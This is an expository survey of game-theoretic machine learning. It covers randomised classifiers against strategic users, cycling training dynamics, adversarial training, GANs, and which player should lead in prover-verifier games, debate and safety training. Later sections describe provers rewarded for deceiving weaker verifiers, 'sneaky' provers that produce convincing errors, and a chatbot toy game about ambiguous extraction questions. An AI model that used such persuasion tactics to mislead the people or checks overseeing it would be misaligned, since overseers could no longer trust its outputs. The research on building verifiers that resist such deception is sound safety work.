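People sometimes alter their own features to get a favourable decision from a classifier, such as approval for a loan. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) let the learner publish a distribution over classifiers and draw a new classifier for each decision. The learner still leads, because people know the distribution before they act. The game is general-sum, so the order of play can still matter even with randomised strategies.

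They give two conditions under which the best distribution should beat every single classifier. First, the best single classifier must make some errors once people respond to it. Second, two classifiers must be tied for best but share no best response, so that people can't game both at once.

Suppose a bank can give each applicant only one of two tests. Creditworthy applicants pass both. The other 20% fail both, but can fake a pass on either for 1.5 each, and a loan is worth 2 to them. If the bank announces which test it will use, they all fake that one, and the bank's error is 20%. If the bank instead flips a coin for each applicant, faking one result is worth only 1 on average and faking both costs 3, so nobody fakes and the error falls to zero.

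But the proof assumes that the applicants' best response is also the worst one for the learner, which isn't always true. Suppose all applicants look alike, 90% of them are creditworthy, and anyone can pass a test by preparing for it at a cost of 1.5. If the bank announces the test, everyone prepares and passes, and the error is 10%. If it flips a coin, nobody prepares, the bank rejects everyone, and the error is 90%. No other distribution can bring the error below 10%, because the bank can't tell the applicants apart. Both conditions hold in this example, so the theorem in the 2025 preprint seems to also require that gaming hurts the learner. The best distribution is still never worse than the best single classifier, since it can put all its weight on that classifier.

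### Secrecy, cost and fairness

The most serious objection is that, as in rock-paper-scissors, mixing works only while the draw stays secret. Meunier and colleagues define the loss of a mixture as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the inputs that the attacker can reach from $x$. The attacker chooses $x'$ before the draw of the classifier $\theta$. If it sees the draw first, the maximum moves inside the average over $\theta$, and the loss becomes the average of the classifiers' separate worst cases. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so some single classifier does at least as well. In the triangle the error goes back to 2/3.

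A company that runs the classifiers on its own servers can keep each draw secret, but making a new draw for every query gives the attacker a new chance each time. In the triangle, each attempt against the mixture succeeds with probability 1/2, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 3/4. A deterministic classifier keeps that chance at 2/3, because it protects one class however often the attacker tries. Mixing therefore suits applications where the average error matters, such as the share of spam that gets through a filter. It is a poor defence when one success is enough, as with a face-recognition lock, unless the company can limit the number of attempts.

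Mixtures also need more memory and computation. In experiments by Meunier and colleagues, training two, three and four networks took about four, eight and twelve times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The extra time goes mainly into training, because each query needs only one of the networks, though the company must store them all. A mixture can also be small. Two classifiers are enough in the triangle example, and the mixtures of Oliehoek and colleagues could be smaller in total than a single GAN, but both examples are far smaller than a modern image model.

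Finally, a rule that requires equal treatment of identical cases could forbid random decisions about people. Two applicants with the same file might get different answers, and the bank could give the rejected one no reason except chance. Supporters of randomisation can reply that it sometimes changes behaviour without changing any decision. In the first bank example, once nobody fakes a result, creditworthy applicants pass whichever test they get and the others fail. That reply doesn't work for the triangle, where the coin flip determines whether an attacked input gets the right label. If the rule applied there, the classifier would have to be deterministic, and its error would be 2/3.

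## The case for studying training dynamics instead of equilibria

Training may not find a game's Stackelberg or mixed equilibrium, even when one has been proven to exist. An engineer starts two networks at random weights and updates them by some rule, and the result depends on the path they take. A third group of researchers therefore studies that path. Their best evidence comes from games in which common training methods circle an equilibrium or move away from it, sometimes even when it is unique and desirable.

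### Going round in rock-paper-scissors

Two rock-paper-scissors players who best-respond to each other's last move cycle forever, from rock to paper to scissors and back. Learners that change their strategy gradually, instead of dropping the old move entirely, also cycle, so abrupt responses alone don't explain the behavior.

Multiplicative weights is a standard smooth rule. Each player keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, and plays each move with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Suppose both players start by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this mix, paper earns 1/4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4, so both players shift from scissors towards paper. Once paper is common, scissors has a positive average payoff, and later rock does.

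If the players adjust continuously, the product of their six probabilities,

$$x_R\, x_P\, x_S\, y_R\, y_P\, y_S ,$$

never changes. Each probability grows, in relative terms, at a rate equal to its move's payoff minus the player's average payoff. The payoffs of a player's three moves add up to zero whatever the opponent does, so its three growth rates add up to minus three times its average payoff. One player's average gain is the other's loss, so the two sums cancel. The product has its maximum of 1/729 at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else can never reach it. In the example both players always have the same probabilities, and each probability swings between about 19% and 50%.

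Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a whole family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". (The "leader" in this name is the strategy with the best record so far, not a player who moves first.) Each player $i$ picks the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises $\langle s_i, x\rangle - h_i(x)$, where $s_i$ lists the running totals of its moves and $h_i$ is a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. If the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium $x^*$ that gives every move a positive probability, the conserved quantity is

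$$G = \sum_i \Big[ \max_x \big(\langle s_i, x\rangle - h_i(x)\big) - \langle s_i, x_i^* \rangle \Big].$$

For multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, $G$ is −1/3 times the logarithm of the product above.

They also show that the motion preserves volume when plotted in terms of the differences between running totals, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Together the two facts imply Poincaré recurrence, which means almost every path returns as close as we like to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties. If no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium.

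The players' time-averaged strategies approach an equilibrium quickly, while their current strategies (the last iterate) keep circling it. Over one full round of the example, each move has an average probability of exactly one third. In general, the averages converge quickly because a player's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues show. For multiplicative weights with three moves, that constant is about 1.1.

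The contrast is extreme in fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the mixture of all the opponent's past moves. Suppose both players start with rock and keep their current move whenever it is tied for the best response. They play rock once, then paper for 3 rounds, scissors for 6, rock for 9, and so on. After 100 runs they have played 14,851 rounds. An opponent who knew only a player's overall frequencies could win at most 0.007 per round on average, but one who knew the player's current move could have won each of the last 297 rounds.

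*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) analyses this pattern in a family of games that extends rock-paper-scissors to any number of moves. Each change of move adds at most a constant to the players' total regret, and the runs lengthen in proportion to that total. $T$ rounds therefore contain at most about $\sqrt{T}$ changes that add to it, and the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper also proves the same rate for gradient descent from almost every starting point if the step size is a large enough constant, although the usual advice is to shrink the steps over time. Both proofs require the players to start from the same strategy and use the same algorithm. Two networks with different roles won't meet these conditions.

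### Games hidden inside networks

Players in rock-paper-scissors adjust probabilities directly, whereas training adjusts weights that determine a network's output. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, model this with hidden bilinear games. The players choose weights $\theta$ and $\phi$, smooth functions $F$ and $G$ turn the weights into strategies, and the strategies meet in an ordinary table game $U$:

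$$r(\theta,\phi) = F(\theta)^\top U\, G(\phi).$$

Matching pennies is a small example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the maximiser wins if the two coins match. Let each player have one weight and show heads with probability $f = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ for the minimiser and $g = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ for the maximiser. The objective is then $4(f-\tfrac12)(g-\tfrac12)$, and $\theta=\phi=0$ is a pure equilibrium in the weights. But under gradient descent ascent with infinitely small steps,

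$$\frac{1}{f(1-f)} + \frac{1}{g(1-g)}$$

stays constant. It has its minimum of 8 at the equilibrium. If training starts at $f=0.8$ and $g=0.5$, it stays at 10.25, and both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. The game has a pure equilibrium, and training never gets there.

Flokas and colleagues prove that training in such games with two hidden moves cycles whenever it starts at a point from which both networks could reach their equilibrium outputs. The time averages of the outputs converge to the equilibrium. With more hidden moves, the paths can be recurrent, as in a hidden version of rock-paper-scissors. With finite simultaneous steps, the conserved quantity never decreases, so any drift is outwards.

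The averages that converge are averages of outputs, not of weights. The two-unit network, for example, has two settings that both output $t$, but averaging those settings gives a network that outputs 0. To use the average, an engineer would have to save many versions of the network and draw one at random each time, which amounts to a mixed strategy.

Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies the minimiser has a more complicated network, whose $f$ has a local maximum of 0.3, and the maximiser's $g$ has a local minimum of 0.3. The minimiser would gain by raising $f$ above one half, and the maximiser by lowering $g$ further. But neither can do this with a small change, and if we nudge either network, training brings it back. Flokas and colleagues prove that games can have such spurious resting points and that training can reach them from a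 whole region of starting points.

### Two easy problems that cycle together

Local peaks and dips might seem to be the real obstacle, in which case training should converge once we rule them out. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules them out for a single learner. It requires a constant $C$ such that at every point $z$,

$$f(z) - \inf f \le C\, |\nabla f(z)|^2 .$$

The slope can then be zero only at a global minimum, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast, even if the function is not convex. The two-sided version requires the same condition to hold for each player's own problem, with the same $C$ whatever the other player does.

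Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth function on a square that satisfies the two-sided condition and still makes training cycle. Both slopes are zero at only one point, the centre, and that point is a pure Nash equilibrium. Near the centre the function is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}x^2 + xy - \frac{\gamma}{2}y^2, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.25,$$

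and paths that start there spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat bends the function so that training conserves the sum of the fourth powers of the two coordinates, measured along axes rotated by 22.5 degrees. Those paths are closed loops, shaped like squares with rounded corners. Cycling remains possible even if one player's problem is strongly convex.

Either player could solve its own problem by gradient descent if the other kept its strategy fixed, so the cycling comes entirely from their interaction. The theorem doesn't apply to every training method, since earlier work proved convergence under the two-sided condition when one player learns much faster than the other. It also covers only infinitely small steps. Mourrat expects finite steps to behave the same way but leaves the proof to later work.

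### A robust classifier that training misses

Adversarial training itself can fail in this way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a linear classifier that predicts a label $y$, which is 1 or −1, from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and the classifier minimises

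$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\, w^\top (x+\delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can shift its mean to zero or beyond.

Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as alternating best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, the classifier retrains fully on the perturbed data, and the two steps repeat. Take a non-robust feature with mean 0.01 for positive examples, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.02. If the feature has a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean to −0.01. The feature now indicates the wrong class, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight, or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03 instead, and the next weight is positive or zero.

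The weights might still converge if they shrank towards zero as they flipped. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many non-robust features whose means are less than $\varepsilon/2$. Each non-robust feature carries little information, but together they predict the label better than the robust one, so the classifier keeps relying on them. If there are enough non-robust features and $\lambda$ is large enough, training never converges.

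Yet this game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply because this attacker isn't penalized for perturbations that don't increase the loss. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts robust features by the full $\varepsilon$ but non-robust ones only by their own mean. The non-robust features then have a mean of zero and are useless to a linear classifier, so it gives them no weight. The attacker can't gain by shifting them differently, because features without weight don't affect the loss. Every Nash equilibrium has this same classifier, which is robust.

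The equilibrium depends on how the attacker breaks ties. When a feature has no weight, every shift is equally good for the attacker, and under the rule that Balcan and colleagues use for adversarial training, the attacker doesn't shift it. The feature is then informative again, and the next classifier will usually use it. Alternating best responses would therefore tend to leave the equilibrium even if they started there.

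For comparison, Balcan and colleagues also put the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised the result directly:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\, w^\top x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The attack now adds $\varepsilon$ to the loss per unit of weight. A non-robust feature can lower the average loss by at most $|\mu_i|$ per unit, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so its best weight is zero.

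| Data | Measure | Alternating best responses | Direct minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Accuracy, no attack | 100% | 70% |
| Artificial | Accuracy under attack | 0% | 70% |
| MNIST, 0 against 1, after 10 rounds | Accuracy under attack | about 20% | about 80% |

The artificial data had 2,000 non-robust features with mean 0.01 and a robust feature that was correct 70% of the time. The budget was 0.02, twice the mean, which is at the boundary of the theorem's assumptions. On MNIST the budget was a quarter of the brightness range. With a budget of half the brightness range, both methods fell to 0%, so direct minimisation also has limits.

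In the MNIST experiments, the two methods were about equally robust when the classifier took only one gradient step per round. With a second step, the alternating method's accuracy under attack fell by 10%, and with a third by almost 20%. Most of the damage from oscillation therefore seems to come from retraining the classifier almost completely against each attack, and engineers may avoid much of it by taking one small step at a time.

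### Stability that comes from competition

In these games, the interaction between the players keeps them from reaching a good solution. *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2019) argues that in GANs, by contrast, training works only because of this interaction.

They reject the usual explanation, which judges a generator by its result against the best discriminator. Because the training set is finite, an unrestricted discriminator can give the training images high scores and everything else low ones. Almost every generator then does as badly as possible, so this standard can't separate good generators from bad ones. Engineers can prevent the discriminator from scoring similar images very differently, but they need a measure of similarity to do so. The usual one, the distance between pixel values, matches human perception poorly.

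Schäfer and colleagues point instead to implicit competitive regularization. By this they mean that training both players together, whether in simultaneous or alternating steps, makes some points stable that would be unstable if one player trained against a fixed opponent. Their simplest example is

$$\min_x \max_y \; x^2 + 10xy + y^2 .$$

For any fixed $x$, the objective is convex in $y$ and the maximiser can increase it without bound, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. Yet when both players train simultaneously with step sizes of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, they converge to the origin. They don't converge there when both step sizes are 0.03. Schäfer and colleagues explain the convergence by the threat of a counterattack. If the maximiser moves to $y=0.1$, it gains 0.01 as long as $x$ stays at 0, but the minimiser can reply with $x=-0.5$, which lowers the objective to −0.24.

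They found the same pattern in a GAN trained on MNIST until it produced good images. When they froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, the discriminator's loss fell to nearly zero, whereas it stayed stable when both networks trained, so the trained pair was not a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar reached the same conclusion about other GANs by freezing the discriminator instead. The over-trained discriminator was also fragile. Its loss shot up after a few generator updates against it, while the original discriminator's loss rose slowly when tested the same way.

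This is good evidence that joint training stabilised the pair, but it doesn't explain why the stable generators should be good ones. To explain that, Schäfer and colleagues assume that a discriminator learns to spot a flaw faster when the flaw is more visible to people. Joint training would then stabilise generators whose flaws are hard to see, because the discriminator learns to exploit those flaws slowly. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by stopping generators at different stages and training a new discriminator against each. The discriminators improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception scores, though all eventually became nearly perfect. This is a correlation on one dataset, and they leave a thorough test of the assumption to others.

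They also tried competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step takes into account how the opponent's simultaneous step will change its own payoff. On CIFAR-10, a Wasserstein GAN trained this way without explicit regularisation had the highest Inception score of all the combinations they compared. The result fits their explanation, but a better optimiser could help for other reasons, and competitive gradient descent needed much more computation than the fastest standard method. Each of its steps is also the Nash equilibrium of a small game that approximates the real one near the current weights, so the method still uses equilibria.

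### Judging the model that training produces

A theory of training paths can predict where a model will end up, but judging whether that outcome is good requires a separate standard. Mourrat's loops are a failure only because they miss an equilibrium that exists, and Flokas and colleagues call a resting point spurious because it doesn't match an equilibrium of the hidden game. Balcan and colleagues judge a classifier by its accuracy under the worst attack, which is close to the standard used in leader-follower research.

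A supporter of the dynamic view can answer that training and testing are separate jobs. Engineers can show a generator's images to people or attack a finished classifier without solving any game. This works well for images, but a classifier's test is only as good as the attack it uses, as the inflated accuracy figures for Pinot and colleagues' mixture suggest. The ideal attack is the one that attains the inner maximum of the leader-follower objective.

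Researchers who favour leader-follower formulations can also reply that these specify a goal, and that alternating best responses is a poor way to pursue it. Balcan and colleagues' results support this reply, because minimising the worst-case loss directly gave the robust classifier. But that method needs a formula for the worst attack, which exists for linear classifiers and not for deep networks.

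Even the example of Schäfer and colleagues can be read as a leader-follower game. If the maximiser leads, the minimiser's best reply to $y$ is $x=-5y$. The leader's payoff is then $-24y^2$, which is largest at $y=0$, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a GAN, the discriminator would be the leader, the reverse of the usual formulation.

Supporters of mixed strategies instead reply that the average play of cycling learners does converge to the equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues' theorem shows that even fictitious play, whose current move is always predictable, produces an average that is hard to exploit. The case is weaker for networks. Flokas and colleagues prove that averages converge only for two hidden moves and suitable starting points. Averaging also can't help a run that has settled at a spurious resting point, because its later networks are all nearly the same.

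## Which player should lead

Researchers who agree that one player should commit first often disagree about which one. Most GAN research makes the generator the leader, but in an example from Schäfer and colleagues, the discriminator's side could lead. The choice matters most when one network has to convince another, because with the wrong leader the game can reward a network for withholding information.

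### Two ways of going first

The leader in a Stackelberg game is the player that fixes its strategy first, even if the other player sends the first message in a round of play. A player's strategy here is the weights that determine what it does in every situation. When someone types a question into a released chatbot, the person sends the first message, but the chatbot is the leader because the company fixed the chatbot's weights long before.

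The result can depend on which player leads, as an invented example shows. A person can ask a chatbot a plain question, which it answers, or an ambiguous one that might get it to reveal something it shouldn't.

| What happens | Person's payoff | Chatbot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, answered | 1 | 3 |
| Ambiguous question, answered | 2 | 1 |
| Ambiguous question, refused | 0 | 0 |

If the chatbot could choose its reply afresh each time, it would answer the ambiguous question, because answering gives it 1 and refusing gives it 0. The person would expect this and ask the ambiguous question, so the chatbot would get 1. If its weights already make it refuse ambiguous questions, and the person knows this, the person asks the plain question and the chatbot gets 3. The person speaks first in both cases, so the chatbot gains only because it has committed to a refusal that would lower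 its payoff if it had to carry it out.

In a zero-sum game, such a commitment doesn't help a player that sees the other's message and can choose a separate reply to each one, because the best reply to plan in advance is also the best reply once the message arrives. But a network produces all its replies with the same weights, so improving one can make another worse. The order in which the players fix their strategies can then matter even in a zero-sum game.

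### Eight orderings for a prover and a verifier

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) worked out how the choice of leader affects a game of persuasion. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input $x$. It is trustworthy but too weak to answer reliably alone. A more capable prover, whose goal is always a yes, sends it one message $z$. If $v(x,z)$ is the probability the verifier assigns to yes, the prover's loss is $-\log v(x,z)$. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The two players therefore have the same goal when the correct answer is yes and opposite goals when it is no.

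Anil and colleagues want the players to arrive at a complete and sound protocol. A protocol is complete if some prover can get a yes whenever yes is correct, and sound if no prover can get a yes when the correct answer is no.

The game also depends on when the players learn the input and its correct answer, which may be before, between or after their choices of weights. There are eight orderings if we include simultaneous choices.

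| Order of events | Is a good protocol always an equilibrium? | Is an equilibrium always a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, problem | Yes | No | Coordination |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood the zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
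| Problem, both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier's weights are chosen after the problem is known. The verifier can then always output the correct answer to that one problem without learning how to check a proof.

Anil and colleagues use a small game to demonstrate flooding the zone. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct answer is yes if it is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can report the input truthfully or always send the message 2. If the prover leads and commits to truthful reports, the verifier learns to give yes a probability of zero whenever the report is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover instead commits to always sending 2, the verifier's best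 response is to give yes a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A leading prover therefore always sends 2, which gives the verifier no information about the input.

The form of the loss is partly responsible. The verifier's best response to each message is to assign yes a probability equal to the share of inputs producing that message for which yes is correct. Averaged over all inputs, these probabilities come to one half whatever the prover does. The logarithm penalises a low probability more than it rewards a high one, so the prover prefers one half every time to a mixture of high and low. A prover that only wanted the highest average probability of yes would be indifferent between the two. The theorem also rests on this single example, so it proves only that a game with a leading prover can go wrong.

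The coordination failure can occur when both players choose at once. Suppose the prover always sends 2 and the verifier always answers one half. The verifier gains nothing by using a message that never varies, and the prover gains nothing by sending proofs to a verifier that ignores them. This is a Nash equilibrium even though a much better protocol is available.

A leading verifier can escape it alone. The argument assumes that the verifier has a sound and complete protocol among its options:

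1. If the verifier commits to that protocol, the prover's best response is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier then makes no errors and its loss is zero.
2. No loss can be lower, so the verifier's loss must be zero in every equilibrium that it leads.
3. If the verifier could be fooled on some input, the prover would fool it there. If it rejected every proof of a true claim, it would be wrong about that claim. Its loss would be above zero in both cases, so the protocol in any equilibrium must be sound and complete.
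4. Conversely, neither player can improve on a sound and complete protocol, so every such protocol is an equilibrium.

The first step has a gap when the prover fixes its strategy before it sees the problem. If the verifier gives a false claim a probability of exactly zero, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does elsewhere, so it has no reason to prove true claims. Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique, which hides this tie between the prover's strategies. Keeping the verifier's probabilities between, say, 0.05 and 0.95 fixes the problem. The prover's loss on a false claim is then 3.0 whatever it sends, while a proof of a true claim cuts its loss from 3.0 to 0.05. In training, Anil and colleagues smooth the verifier's probabilities in a similar way.

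### A prover that anticipates the verifier

Gradient descent also leads a prover to flood the zone if the prover accounts for the verifier's response. In a slightly larger version of the game, the prover can send 1 only when the input is 1, so that message is a proof. It can send 0 only when the input is 0, and it can send 2 at any time. Suppose it sends 2 half the time for each input. A well-trained verifier then gives yes a probability close to 1 after a proof and one half after a 2.

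If the prover treats this verifier as fixed, it gains by sending proofs more often, because the slope of its loss, summed over the two inputs, is $-\log 2$, or about −0.69. But each true claim that it moves from 2 to 1 makes a remaining 2 stronger evidence of a false claim. A leading prover accounts for this effect, which adds 1 to the slope and makes it about +0.31, so it sends fewer proofs. Anil and colleagues prove that a prover that treats the verifier as fixed learns to prove every true claim, given suitable learning rates, and that a leading prover ends up sending only uninformative messages. The verifier adapts quickly in both calculations, but only the leading prover anticipates this.

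They trained for a Nash equilibrium because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium take a lot of computation. They then tested whether the verifier could have led by freezing it and continuing to train the prover, and by separately searching for messages that would make the verifier accept. If the verifier's protocol was sound, neither method should have produced false acceptances.

One task used 10-by-10-pixel images with a red or blue plus sign somewhere in them. The verifier could examine only part of each image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, it accepted every true claim. It also rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of false claims backed by directly optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The paper's tables label these rejection rates as precision and the captions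 label them as specificity, but only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The comparison shows that a verifier needs training against a prover with an incentive to mislead. It is thin evidence about training in general, because the task is tiny and the figures come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier was strongest.

### Verifiers that sometimes make mistakes

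The theorem about leading verifiers assumes a perfect protocol is available. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, allow protocols that are wrong with small probability and prove that the equivalence can then fail in both directions.

An invented example suggests why. Verifier A always accepts certain false claims, which make up 1% of inputs, and is otherwise correct. Verifier B accepts every true claim, but also accepts any false claim with probability 10%. If half the claims are false, A is wrong 1% of the time and B 5% of the time, so a leader that minimises its average loss chooses A. But B has the better protocol. A prover that finds the false claims A accepts can fool it every time, whereas B rejects any particular false claim with probability 90%, and repeating the check with fresh randomness makes an error even less likely.

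Making the verifier the leader is not enough if it minimises its average error, so Hammond and Adam-Day use the worst case instead. Their verifier minimises the sum of its highest error rate on any true claim and its highest error rate on any false one. The sum is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the verifier now chooses B. They prove that, with these losses, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of the game with the verifier as leader.

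They also let the players exchange several messages. To check that two networks of points and links have the same structure, a verifier can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. This verifier leads and sends the first message, whereas Anil and colleagues' verifier leads but sends no messages.

A prover that must also keep information secret needs to lead as well as follow. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier should learn the answer and nothing more, whatever strategy it uses to extract extra information. Hammond and Adam-Day model this with a second verifier, which tries to extract that information and chooses its strategy after the prover. The prover therefore leads this second verifier while following the one it has to convince.

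A test on Python programs, some with a bug inserted, used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. The two protocols with back-and-forth questioning raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. This supports letting the verifier ask questions, but it is weak evidence about which player should lead, because the training did not use a method designed to find an equilibrium with a leader.

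### Mathematics that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea of a leading verifier to models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school mathematics problems. The prover now chooses its own answer and writes out a solution. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium led by the verifier again corresponds to a complete and sound protocol. The proof assumes that some available verifier can classify every solution correctly, which a small language model can't be expected to do.

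In each round of training, they train a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, freeze it, and then train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. In their main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors. Separate attacks on the verifiers also took longer to succeed, and larger verifiers resisted these attacks better.

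The game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised ones. Training with the game kept solutions as easy to judge as before, but raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

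Kirchner and colleagues' results don't test the theorem closely. One of their rewards matched its assumptions fairly well, always ranking a solution that suited the prover's role above one that didn't. Training went worse with this reward than with a second one, which broke the assumptions by penalising every solution with a below-average score. They suspect that under the first reward the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A small classifier could still separate the two late in training. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

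In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracies from the 2024 work at about 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. They attribute the gap to making one model both solve the problems and write solutions that a verifier can check. In their version, one model learns to solve the problems and is then frozen, and a translator rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The verifier still leads, and they prove that the new game's equilibria correspond to translators that keep the solver's answer and write checkable solutions.

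They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, as solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it was bound to be almost exactly as accurate as the solver. The design removes most of the loss in accuracy, but we don't yet know whether its solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test that with people. They also note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

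### A debate that the prover has to lead

The order reverses in prover-estimator debate, a method for judging questions too complex for a person to check in full. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They examine that claim in the same way, and after several rounds a human judges a claim small enough to check directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong one.

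The protocol is a response to arguments that contain an error no one can find. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes and Alice claims that it is prime. A standard test quickly shows that she is wrong, but she can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains one. In an older form of debate, Bob has to identify the false claim, which means finding a factor, and no one knows how to do that efficiently for large numbers. In the new version, he can assign probabilities instead. If there are ten ranges and neither player can locate the one false claim, he gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice probably picks a true one, where his probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01, so she gains very little from an error that she can't find herself.

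Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two reasons why Alice must lead. An honest Alice does well against every Bob, so she can safely commit first. Bob has no strategy that works against every Alice, so the proof builds one for a particular Alice. It repeatedly consults her strategy to find which errors she could spot, and adjusts Bob's probabilities until she can no longer tell them from the truth. This construction requires Alice's strategy to be fixed, and it keeps Bob's computation from growing far beyond hers.

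The payoffs give a leading Alice a reason to be right. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and $\rho$ a measure of how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts. An honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. Against any other Alice there is a Bob who holds her to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right half the time therefore earns only about half as much as one who is always right. In Anil and colleagues' game a leading prover does best by saying nothing, because it wants a yes even when yes is wrong. Alice can argue for either answer, and she is paid for agreeing with a well-calibrated estimate and for exposing errors in it. The two results don't contradict each other, because changing the prover's reward can change which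 player should lead.

Debate is also a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, so its value would not depend on which player leads if both could randomise freely. But the theorem guarantees only that there is a computationally feasible Bob for each Alice, and not that one mixture of Bobs works against every Alice.

The guarantee requires that the prover can answer every claim that comes up and that small errors in the claims do not overturn the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would mean reversing the findings of a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. With that value and $d=2$, guaranteeing that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions requires each condition to hold on about 99.98% of them. Correct arguments can lose if they depend delicately on every step. The computation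 Bob needs also grows at least eightfold with each extra claim per round. The result is theoretical, and an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem that three of the researchers later found and fixed.

### Safety training for language models

In safety training, an attacker writes prompts and a defender learns to handle them. In MAGIC (2026), the attacker moves first. The paper uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including prompts that no one would send. In the chatbot example, this rules out refusal, so the person asks the ambiguous question and the chatbot answers.

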